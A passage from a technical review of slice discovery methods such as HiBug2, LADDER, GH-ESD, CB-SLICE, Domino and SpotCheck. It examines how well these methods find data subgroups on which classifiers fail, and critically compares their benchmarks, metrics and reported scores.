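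Even rough slices were good enough to find weak groups. The classifiers were significantly less accurate on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven and wrongly flagged one other. For comments about women, SemSlicer's slice matched the true group with an F1 score of only 42.5%. The classifier's accuracy was 93.5% on all comments, 87.3% on the true group and 89.4% on the slice, so the slice understated the gap by about a third. Labeling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70 with SemSlicer, against an estimated $432 with crowd workers.

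All 26 criteria came from the datasets' own labels, so the experiment did not test whether people can think of the right criteria. A small case study suggests that thinking of them is harder. A researcher who asked for texts about gender got many that merely contained gendered pronouns, and realized that the texts of interest were about power imbalance.

### Letting a model propose the attributes

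Other methods also propose the candidate failures automatically. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) used ChatGPT to suggest attributes relevant to a task, such as age or hair color for pictures of people. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, then labeled the images, and HiBug looked for attributes shared by the images that the classifier handled poorly.

The quality of the results depends on the list of attributes. Chen, Zhao and Xu found that HiBug's attributes mostly described the main object and neglected the background. Some were also ambiguous. The values for "wheel", for example, mixed shapes with colors. Their successor method, HiBug2, works as follows:

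1. Prompt one of OpenAI's GPT models for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. Some prompts show the model pairs of images from the dataset and ask how they differ. Others ask which features could make two classes easy to confuse.
2. Draw up a list of allowed values for each attribute, extend it after looking at a sample of the images, and have the model label every image.
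3. Check combinations of values, adding one attribute at a time and dropping any combination with fewer than ten images, much as SliceLine does.
4. Discard a combination if the model under test does better on it than on a broader combination that contains it.

With four attributes per slice, this search was about 510 times as fast as trying every combination.

Chen and colleagues counted a combination as an error slice if the model scored more than 0.2 lower on it than it did overall. On photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. One slice suggests that ResNet-18 confuses white teddy bears that are not holding anything with polar bears.

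Few people would read a thousand slices, and some of the slices are probably due to chance. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 78% in the team's retraining experiment. About 5% of the time, a classifier with that accuracy would get at least five of ten random images wrong, enough to meet the definition of an error slice. Chen and colleagues argue that a few labeling mistakes would not change a slice's average much, which is reasonable for a slice of 500 images but not for a slice of ten.

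HiBug2 also tries to predict error slices that the validation images don't reveal. It either replaces one value in a known error slice with a similar one or prompts GPT for combinations of values likely to cause mistakes. In tests on image classification, object detection and human pose estimation, performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below overall performance. The predicted slices can combine attributes in new ways, but only attributes already on the list.

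The team then used the slices to choose 500 new training images for ResNet-18. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 83.2% when HiBug chose the images and 81.7% with random images. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having more data.

### Proposing from the model's mistakes

HiBug2 draws up its attributes without looking at which images the model gets wrong. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use the mistakes to generate hypotheses. LADDER fits a linear map π from the classifier's features Φ(X) to an embedding space shared by images and text, like CLIP's. For each class, it then computes

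Δ = average of π(Φ(X)) over correct images − average of π(Φ(X)) over misclassified images

This difference points toward whatever the correctly classified images have and the others lack. LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match Δ from a collection of image captions or radiology reports, much as Domino retrieves phrases. It then gives the sentences, but not the images, to GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes five test sentences for each. LADDER scores each image by how well it matches an attribute's test sentences and treats low-scoring images as lacking the attribute. These images form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the whole class.

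For collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest drains. LADDER reported an accuracy of about 98% for patients with drains and 31% for those without. The second figure is probably too low, since Ghosh and colleagues measured 60.3% for the standard classifier on patients without drains when they used separate drain labels. The figures probably differ because LADDER scores the images using the classifier's own features. An X-ray that the classifier fails to recognize as a collapsed lung may also get a low score for drains, even if a drain is present, which would put too many failures in the group "without drains". Naming the attribute first does not solve the zebra problem if the matching depends on the model being tested.

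Using recorded facts avoids this difficulty. When Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o patient records for a breast cancer classifier, it proposed age as an attribute. The recorded ages confirmed a 19.5% gap in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients.

LADDER can only propose what its text mentions. On ordinary photographs, descriptions written by a vision-language model worked about as well as captions, but on chest X-rays real radiology reports worked better.

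### Testing hypotheses on individual objects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, argue that combinations of tags describe an object detector's failures poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify what is hiding the bicycle, and no simple combination expresses "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Their method uses whole phrases and tests them on individual objects, since a detector may miss only one of a dozen cars in a street photograph, such as the one behind a fence.

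The phrases come from two sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short description of the task and lists situations that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of the images, and Gemini turns the recurring features into further hypotheses. Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model, then judges whether each hypothesis fits each object. Its score is

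c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the raw values the model computes for the answers "yes" and "no". If z_yes is larger by 2, c is 0.88.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c increases. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and moves a window along the list. It fits a line relating errors to c in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. The hypothesis "suitcases that will not close" passed, while "very distant cars" did not.

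This test is lenient, because a window may contain as few as five objects and a single steep window is enough to pass. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. It did about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77, and remained stable after a correction for multiple tests, so it seems the safer choice.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, to test the method. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. The team then replaced the models' predictions on all other objects with the correct answers, so the benchmark contains no errors outside the defined slices.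 Scores may be lower on real data, which are messier.

The table shows precision on the top 5, 10 and 20 objects for the detection slices. FACTS is a clustering method that first exaggerates a classifier's reliance on spurious features. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt FACTS and HiBug to work with objects.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| HiBug2, also using Gemini | 77% | 63% | 52% |
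| HiBug | 34% | 31% | 26% |
| FACTS | 35% | 28% | 20% |

GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the expert slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71%. However, Gemini generated GH-ESD's hypotheses and also determined which descriptions matched.

The benchmark provides little evidence about failures that are hard to imagine. Hypotheses based only on Gemini's general knowledge achieved a precision-at-10 of 62%, compared with 21% for those drawn only from the images and 73% for both together. A language model can probably predict that hidden bicycles and tilted faces cause errors, but it may not predict a fault specific to one hospital's scanner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and their working version of the tool lets people contribute at each stage.

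They also retrained a detector to handle bicycles partly hidden by people, which raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining raised it only to 28.6, but used a learning rate one fifth as high, so the slices may not account for the whole difference.

### Searching among a model's own concepts

Some models have a vocabulary built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then uses only these to predict the class. CB-SLICE, introduced by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, looks for error slices among these concepts. It first measures how much each concept affects the answer on the misclassified images:

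T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is the model's class probabilities. The terms ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the class probabilities with the concept set to absent or present, and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average T in each class, then fits a mixture model that groups misclassified images with similar true and predicted concepts. It describes each slice by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

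CB-SLICE can show where a mistake began. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, it found a slice in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the model read both digits correctly but had rarely seen that combination in training.

Konforti and colleagues compared precision-at-10 on four datasets with known error slices. One is MetaShift, in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and another is MNIST-Sum, the digit task.

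| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| MetaShift | 82% | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% |
| MNIST-Sum | 95% | 44% | 17% | 50% | 5% |

In all four datasets, the concept list included the attributes that defined the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. The experiment therefore did not test CB-SLICE with the relevant concept missing, and Konforti and colleagues expect it to do worse with incomplete lists. CB-SLICE also works only on concept bottleneck models, so someone with an ordinary classifier would have to train a new model, whose failures might differ from the original's.

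CB-SLICE also has the zebra problem because it groups only misclassified images. One Waterbirds slice consisted of land birds pictured on water, yet the model classified about 80% of all such birds correctly. The concepts suggested a narrower cause, that the model mispredicted the birds' size.

### How the scores change between teams

Each comparison was run by the team that built the winning method, so the scores that rival teams report for the same methods are a useful check. HiBug2's precision-at-10 was 63% on Apple's benchmark but only 20% to 60% in Konforti and colleagues' tests. LADDER's scores were more consistent. Ghosh and colleagues used its hypotheses to retrain a Waterbirds classifier and reported 91.4% accuracy on the group it handled worst, while Zhang and colleagues repeated the retraining ten times and got an average of 89.6%.

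The largest discrepancy is in Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues report 100%, a figure taken from earlier work, while Konforti and colleagues found 53% when they tested it on an ordinary classifier. The choice of validation data may explain much of the gap. In the official validation set, background is no longer correlated with bird type, so the failing groups are well represented. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where those groups are rare. People who do not yet know about a failure are likely to have validation data that resembles the training set in this way.

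## Planted slices in 1,235 image, X-ray and EEG settings

Researchers first evaluated slice discovery methods mostly by running them on a few models, looking at the groups they returned and judging whether those groups made sense. This could not show which slices a method had missed, because nobody has a complete list of the slices on which an ordinary model fails. Datasets with known weak groups, such as Waterbirds, help, but there are only a few. To test Domino on a larger scale, Eyuboglu and colleagues chose slices, built models that fail on them, and checked how often a method recovered those slices.

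### Building a setting

Each test case, called a setting, consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and labels that mark the members of one or more planted slices. The slice discovery method receives the dataset and the classifier but not the slice labels.

The data came from CelebA, ImageNet, MIMIC-CXR (377,110 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, labeled for 14 conditions) and a set of 12-second electroencephalograms, or EEGs, which record brain activity and can show seizures. Annotations in these datasets let the team choose a target for the classifier to predict and an attribute to define the slice. They then selected examples or changed labels to reproduce one of the three usual causes of error slices:

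- For a rare slice, they made a subclass only 1% to 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the target and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8.
- For a noisy label slice, they gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of a subclass.

To create a correlation of α between attributes Y and C in *n* examples, the number of examples that have both attributes must be

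n_both = α(n − 1)·s_Y·s_C + n_Y·n_C / n

Here n_Y and n_C are the numbers of examples with each attribute, and s_Y and s_C are the attributes' standard deviations. The appendix gives the standard deviation as μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of examples with the attribute, but that is the variance, so the example below uses its square root. Suppose the target is whether a person is wearing a necktie, the other attribute is eyeglasses, and each appears in half of 10,000 photographs.

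| | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie and glasses | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Necktie, no glasses | 500 | 2,000 |
| Glasses, no necktie | 500 | 2,000 |
| Neither | 4,500 | 3,000 |

The two middle rows are the planted slices. A classifier that predicted a necktie whenever it detected glasses would be right on 90% of the first dataset but only 60% of the second, so training on the second dataset favors this shortcut much less. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore accepted a trained model only if its accuracy on the slice was worse by more than 10 percentage points.

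In their tutorial, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a necktie classifier on 30,000 CelebA photographs in which neckties and glasses had a correlation of 0.8. It correctly classified 99.1% of people without neckties, but only about half of the people without neckties who wore glasses. Domino returned ten groups. The ten top-ranked photographs in one group all showed people with glasses and no necktie, and Domino's phrases described the slice correctly.

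The full benchmark has 1,235 settings with trained models:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEGs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Correlation slices make up 57% of the settings and photographs make up 80%, so an average over the whole benchmark is a poor guide to results on EEGs or rare diseases.

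### Trained and simulated models

For images, the trained models were ResNet-18 networks that started from random weights. A drawback of training a real network is that it may develop weaknesses nobody planted. For example, a necktie classifier might also do badly on blurred photographs. A method that returned these photographs would have found a real error slice, but the benchmark would count this as a failure.

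Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created another 1,603 settings with simulated models, which involve no network. They drew each "prediction" at random from a distribution that depends only on the example's true label and whether the example is in the slice. A simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice. Outside it, the model is right 75% of the time for photographs and 80% of the time for X-rays and EEGs. Errors outside the slice are random, so there is probably no other error slice to find, and a method that misses the planted one has failed.

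Simulated settings are also easier. Their accuracy gap is 35 or 40 points, while a trained model could qualify with a gap just above 10. Methods often scored higher on the simulated models, which Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute to the larger gaps and the absence of competing slices. Simulated models also have no activations, so these settings cannot test methods that cluster a classifier's own features.

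### What counts as found

Domino found 36% of the planted slices. According to the paper's introduction, earlier methods found the slices in at most 23% of settings, but the abstract reports a 12-point improvement, which implies 24%. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, unrounded figures of 35.6% and 23.4% would give a gap of 12.2 points, and all three published numbers would be correct. The paper does not give unrounded figures, so this is a guess.

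A larger uncertainty is what counts as finding a slice. Success depends on the threshold β in the formal definition, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives its value. If 60% of a group's members came from the slice, the group would count as a success with β at 0.5 but a failure with β at 0.8. The 36% therefore shows that Domino did better than its rivals under some common standard, but not how strict that standard was.

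It is also unclear whether the 36% refers to slices or settings. The abstract mentions "1,235 slices", but 1,235 is the number of settings, and some settings have several slices. When Yu and colleagues reran the test on the 886 publicly available settings, the classifier did better on some of the planted slices than it did overall, so those were not error slices. They therefore used only the worst slice in each setting.

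The more detailed results avoid β by averaging precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. Each method forms its groups on validation data, then ranks separate test examples by how strongly they belong to each group. The benchmark scores the group that best matches the planted slice. An average precision-at-10 of 57% therefore does not mean that a method found 57% of the slices.

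### Results for embeddings

To compare embeddings, Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the same Domino mixture model on each one. The table shows precision-at-10 on simulated models, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them. The ConVIRT network was trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and the EEG network on recordings paired with neurologists' reports.

| Data | Embedding trained with text | Best embedding trained without text |
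|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP, 57.0% (55.4–58.6) | BiT, about 48% |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT, 76.5% (74.7–78.4) | BiT, 69.5% (67.4–71.6) |
| EEGs | EEG and reports, 69.7% (60.5–78.4) | Seizure classifier, 53.2% (45.9–60.8) |

CLIP also beat a network with random weights by 23 points. The random network still scored about 34%, so a large part of CLIP's score does not depend on a good embedding.

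The X-ray comparison does not isolate the effect of text. The team trained ConVIRT on X-rays from the same hospital collection as the test images (though from different patients), while BiT learned from ordinary photographs. Some of the seven-point gain could come from training on X-rays rather than from the reports. The EEG gain is larger, but it comes from only 30 settings, and the two confidence intervals just overlap.

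On photographs with trained models, CLIP's advantage over BiT disappeared. Both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points, although the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. The Stanford AI Lab post claims that embeddings trained with text outperform the others by "at least 9 percentage-points", but in the paper the gain was seven points on simulated X-ray models and zero on trained photograph models. The paper's results do support using a large pretrained network instead of the classifier's own features when the cause of failure may be rarity or bad labels.

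### Results for grouping and descriptions

Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the embedding fixed and compared ways of forming the groups. On rare slices and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 63.9%, which they describe as 105% better than GEORGE, the next-best method. This implies a precision of about 31% for GEORGE.

The competing methods all used the embeddings trained with text, so their setup differed from their developers' own. Spotlight's minimum region size of 2% may also have been too large for the rarest subclasses.

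On correlation slices, the mixture model did worse than a baseline called ConfusionSDM, which sorts examples into the cells of the confusion matrix and ignores their content. The necktie dataset with a correlation of 0.8 shows why this can work. Suppose the classifier gets half of each planted slice wrong and 5% of everything else. It then makes 250 false positives on people with glasses and 225 on people without them, so 53% of all false positives belong to the slice. A rare slice is much harder to find this way. If a subclass supplies 100 of the 5,000 images in its class and the classifier has the same error rates, only 50 of the class's 295 false negatives, or 17%, come from the subclass.

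A confusion matrix takes seconds to make, so a method that cannot beat it on correlation slices adds little there beyond a description. More than half of the benchmark's trained settings involve correlation slices. The 105% figure excludes these settings, which the Stanford AI Lab post does not mention.

Domino's descriptions did fairly well. The team measured how often the planted slice's name, or a synonym, appeared among the highest-ranked phrases for photographs.

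| Slice type | Ranked first | Among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

According to the abstract, Domino generated the exact name in 35% of settings, but that matches only the result for rare slices. The average weighted by the number of trained settings would be about 39%. These are strong results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the planted slices were easy to name because they came from ImageNet's class names and CelebA's list of attributes, and a real failure might have no such name.

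### The weakness of precision-at-10

Precision-at-10 depends on only ten examples. If 60% of a large group belongs to the slice, ten random members will typically include between about four and eight from the slice. Averaging over hundreds of settings removes most of this noise, but not the bias from scoring only the best match. For example, people with glasses and no necktie make up 20% of the photographs in the necktie dataset when the correlation is 0.2. If a method returned ten random groups of these photographs, ten images from any one group would include two such people on average, but the best of the ten groups would include about four. The method would therefore score about 41% even though its groups were random. A similar effect may explain part of the 34% that the network with random weights achieved.

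The ten top-ranked examples can also be unrepresentative of their group. Yu and colleagues scored Domino on its top ten, on its top 25 and by average precision, which takes the ranking of all the examples into account:

| Slice type | Top 10 | Top 25 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 36.2% | 33.8% | 29.9% |
| Rare | 52.5% | 52.3% | 37.7% |
| Noisy label | 51.7% | 50.0% | 31.3% |

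Domino ranked some members of the slice near the top and many others much lower. A competing method by Yu and colleagues shows the same decline, from 61.1% to 52.4% on rare slices and from 60.6% to 38.4% on noisy-label slices.

The rerun's results also conflict with the original paper on which slices are hardest. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that methods generally did worst on rare slices, but in the rerun, Domino did worst on correlation slices. The public release includes all 520 correlation settings for photographs but only 118 of the 177 rare ones, and using only the worst slice in each setting may also have changed the results.

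Konforti and colleagues measured what share of the whole matched group belonged to the known slice. For Domino on ordinary classifiers, they found:

| Dataset | Top 10 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% |
| CelebA | 61% | 49% |
| MetaShift | 75% | 58% |
| MNIST-Sum | 44% | 14% |

In Waterbirds, the two known slices together make up about 5% of the images, so a random group would contain about 2.5% from each. Domino's matched groups contained only about twice that share, even though about half of their top ten images belonged to the slice. Looking at the top ten would therefore give a useful hint, but retraining the classifier on the whole group would mean using mostly irrelevant images. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the whole group is biased toward small, pure groups, which may cover little of the slice.

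### False reports and unplanted failures

The benchmark does not penalize false reports, so a method that returns one accurate group and nine meaningless ones scores the same as one that returns only the accurate group. In the necktie tutorial, the published code scores the sixth of Domino's ten groups, and a user without slice labels would have had to go through all ten to find it. Every setting contains at least one planted slice, so the benchmark cannot test what a method would return for a classifier with no error slices.

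The benchmark also can't test failures that the annotations leave out. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* gives the example of a hip fracture classifier that relies on the frequency signature of one hospital's scanner. This would be a serious fault, but X-ray collections don't usually label the pattern, so nobody could plant it by selecting examples this way. The planted slices are based on features that people had already thought to record, such as eyeglasses, which image captions also tend to mention. CLIP and similar networks therefore probably do better on these slices than they would on unfamiliar failures.

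Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give practitioners "a false sense of security" and advise them to keep testing models on accurately labeled, representative data. Given the 36% figure, a search that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose a classifier has an even chance of having an error slice of the planted kind, and whoever inspects Domino's groups always recognizes a slice Domino has found and never mistakes a meaningless group for one. If the inspection turns up nothing, the chance that the classifier has such a slice falls only from 50% to 39%.

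## Planted slices when every true failure is known

Domino's benchmark could not measure false reports, because a network trained on real data may have error slices that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck, which draws images of simple shapes and trains classifiers to fail on some of them. SpotCheck chooses every feature of every image, so they could check that each classifier failed on the planted slices and nowhere else. They could then count the slices a method missed and the groups it reported by mistake.

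### How SpotCheck works

Each image has a white or grey background, plain or speckled, and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, solid or striped. A ResNet-18 learns to tell whether the image contains a square.

For each test, the program picks six to eight features to vary, with two equally likely values each. It then defines one to three error slices, each specifying five to seven features. One slice might be all images with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text, which is five features because the square's presence, color and texture count separately.

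The program plants the failure by giving every training image in the slice the wrong label. The test images keep their correct labels. Plumb and colleagues confirmed that the trained classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them.

The slices are small. If a slice requires a square, each further feature halves its size, so a slice with five features, including the square, contains about 6% of the images with squares, and a slice with seven contains about 1.6%.

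A set of failures can have more than one correct description, even when researchers have full control of the images. Suppose a classifier fails on every image that has a grey background or a striped square. These failures could be divided into "grey" and "striped but not grey", or into "striped" and "grey but not striped". Both divisions are correct, but a method that returned the second would score zero against an answer key containing the first. SpotCheck rules out such cases by requiring any two of a classifier's slices to specify different values for at least two of the same features.

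### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Plumb and colleagues first measure how pure a returned group G is with respect to a true slice T:

precision(G, T) = (number of images in both G and T) / (number of images in G)

A group belongs to a slice if this precision reaches a threshold, which is 80% in SpotCheck. GEORGE's cluster of CelebA faces in which only 14% were blond men would fail, although 14% is far above chance. The threshold is high because a person will struggle to see what a group is about if most of its images are irrelevant.

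The recall of a slice is the share of its images that appear in any of the groups belonging to it. A method covers the slice if recall also reaches 80%. Without this requirement, a group that is pure but too narrow could be enough. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but the returned images all showed men wearing glasses, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased by gender. Recall counts all the groups together because a reader who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the problem is zebras.

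The discovery rate is the share of a classifier's true slices that the method covers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true slice. Suppose a classifier has two error slices, A with 100 images and B with 50, and a method returns four groups that do not overlap:

| Rank | Images in group | From slice A | From slice B | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
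| 1 | 60 | 54 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 45 | 64% |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 85% |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 17% |

The first and third groups belong to A and together contain 88 of its 100 images, so the method covers A. The second group contains most of B but is not pure enough to belong to it, so the discovery rate is 50%. For the false discovery rate, Plumb and colleagues count only the groups down to the last one the method needed to reach its discovery rate. Here that is the third, so the useless fourth group does not count. Of the first three groups, only the second is false, so the false discovery rate is 33%.

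With thresholds of 50%, the second group would belong to B and cover 90% of it, and the first group alone would cover A. The same output would then have a discovery rate of 100% and a false discovery rate of zero.

Later studies have often measured only precision on the top-ranked examples. Zhang and colleagues explain that returned and true slices can split or merge, which makes recall sensitive to the rule for matching them. This objection is fair, but only a measure of recall will show that a method has found ten clear examples of one failure and missed two other failures.

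### Results on the synthetic images

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 classifiers. Each method received only the test images containing squares and could return up to ten groups.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |

The false discovery rates understate the share of false groups a user would see. They leave out groups ranked below the last useful one, and a user would not know which one that is. They also leave out every classifier for which the method found none of the true failures, because Plumb and colleagues saw no clear way to decide how many groups to count.

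These classifiers are also unusually easy to diagnose. If a classifier has a single slice with five features and misclassifies all of it along with 1% of the other images, then about 87% of its mistakes on images with squares come from the slice. A method that returned every mistake as one group would cover the slice and have a false discovery rate of zero. With two such slices, each would make up only 47% of that group, and the method would fail. So the test mostly measures how well a method separates several slices and how well it handles very small ones.

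*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* later repeated part of the test with fewer features. Its own method, InfEmbed, had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (91% against 85%) but also a higher false discovery rate (15% against 7%). The discovery rates the paper lists for the other three methods are identical to the original ones, so they probably come from the earlier paper.

### Results on photographs

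Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. The classifiers learned to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Half of the planted slices were meant to be broad, such as "zebras", and half narrow, such as "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". As before, every training image in a slice had the wrong label.

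The team had less control with real photographs. Some classifiers performed well on a slice despite the wrong labels, so the team kept only those whose recall (the share of positive images they recognized) was at least 20 points lower inside every planted slice than outside it. That left 65 of 90. The team also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% because they expected the search to be harder.

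A smaller experiment used OpenImages, another large photograph collection. The classifiers had to distinguish birds from other animals, and each planted slice was one kind of bird. A method had to recover only 30% of a slice to cover it.

| Method | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 9% | 39% |
| Spotlight | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 38% | 57% |
| PlaneSpot | 48% | 61% |

On COCO, every discovery rate fell sharply despite the looser thresholds, and the best method missed about half of the slices. The OpenImages rates are higher, but that test had no narrow slices and the lowest recall threshold. Neither experiment has a false discovery rate, because a group that matches no planted slice might still be a real failure.

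Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO partly because it uses CLIP embeddings. CLIP learned from photographs and captions, so it probably represents zebras better than it represents striped squares. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own features on the synthetic images, its discovery rate rose from 64% to 80% and its false discovery rate fell from 7% to 2%. The embedding therefore accounts for about two-thirds of PlaneSpot's 24-point lead over Domino in discovery rate on that test.

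### What makes a slice hard to find

SpotCheck varies the number of slices, their size and their features independently, which lets the team estimate the effect of each.

As the number of slices rose from one to three, all four methods covered a smaller share of them, and more of the groups they returned were false. *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (Plumb et al.), an earlier version of the study, had already reported poor results with several slices. On COCO, classifiers were less likely to learn narrow slices when there were several, so the team could not directly compare classifiers with one, two and three slices. They therefore trained another 82 classifiers with only broad slices, and discovery rates again generally fell as the number of slices rose.

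The methods also generally did worse on narrowly defined slices. On the synthetic images, every method except Spotlight covered fewer of the slices defined by seven features than of those defined by five. On COCO, all four did worse on slices such as "elephants with people" than on slices such as "zebras". Narrower slices are also rarer, so these experiments don't show whether the detailed definitions or the shortage of examples caused the difficulty.

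All the methods did worse on slices that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. This may be because the last hidden layer of a ResNet averages over the whole image and so retains little about where things are. Barlow and Domino, which use embeddings from other networks, were more sensitive to the type of feature than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embeddings.

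The results depend on settings that a user would have to guess. Plumb and colleagues tuned one main setting for each method on 20 extra classifiers whose slices they knew. The table shows the discovery rate at the lowest, best and highest values they tried.

| Method | Setting | Lowest | Best | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 7% (at 3) | 48% (at 11) | 48% (at 12) |
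| Spotlight | Minimum size of the region | 49% (at 0.5%) | 88% (at 1%) | 48% (at 4%) |
| Domino | γ | 48% (at 5) | 72% (at 10) | 60% (at 20) |
| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence, w | 57% (at 0) | 95% (at 0.025) | 87% (at 0.1) |

Spotlight did equally well on average with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings found markedly different slices, depending on how many features defined the slice. This would be expected if slices of 6% and 1.6% need regions of different sizes. A classifier that fails on slices of both sizes may have no single best setting, and running the search with several settings would produce more groups to read.

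PlaneSpot's results also depend on how many dimensions it reduces the embedding to. On another 50 classifiers, it covered about 85% of the slices with two or four dimensions, 66% with eight and 53% with 16. One possible reason is that the confidence score has less influence when it is combined with more coordinates.

In practice, people tend to use default settings. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which tested how people interpret the output of these methods, ran PlaneSpot with w at 0.025, the value that had worked best on the drawings of squares. Nobody knows whether this value works well on photographs.

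### Merged slices

To find out why the methods missed slices, Plumb and colleagues sorted the images in those slices into four categories. Some images were in no returned group. Others were in a group that belonged to their slice but did not cover enough of it. Others were in a merged group, in which at least 80% of the images came from true slices but no single slice supplied enough of them. The rest were in an impure group, which had too many images from outside all the slices. The table shows the average share of a missed slice's images in each category.

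| Method | In no group | In a correct group | In a merged group | In an impure group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

Merging accounts for at least a third of the images in every row. It is hard for a user to notice because a merged group can have an error rate of nearly 100%, and all its members can be real failures. But the members share only what the two slices have in common, so the user may see no pattern or may name one that is too broad.

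Two slices could be merged because the embedding places them in the same region or because the clustering step joins them. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten classifiers where merging was worst. For eight of the ten, the true slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering step had joined groups that the embedding kept separate. They suggest showing the map to a person, who could draw the boundaries, but they did not test this systematically.

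SpotCheck may exaggerate the problem. Its rule against ambiguous slices requires a classifier's slices to specify some of the same features, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that each additional slice is more closely related to the earlier ones. Unrelated failures in an ordinary classifier might be easier to separate. But natural slices, unlike SpotCheck's, can overlap. When Chen and colleagues repaired one of HiBug2's error slices, accuracy also improved on slices that shared a tag with it. In such cases it is unclear whether a method that returns one group has merged two failures or correctly found one.

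### Comparison with the 36% result

Domino covered 64% of the slices in SpotCheck and 38% on COCO, and found 36% in its developers' own benchmark, but the three figures measure different things.

| | Domino's benchmark | SpotCheck | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Photographs, X-rays, EEGs | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
| Wrong training labels in the slice | None, or 1% to 30% | All | All |
| Required gap | More than 10 points of accuracy | None set, but nearly 100 points in practice | At least 20 points of recall |
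| What counts as found | Precision above an unstated threshold | Precision and recall of 80% | Precision and recall of 50% |
| Domino's result | 36% | 64% | 38% |

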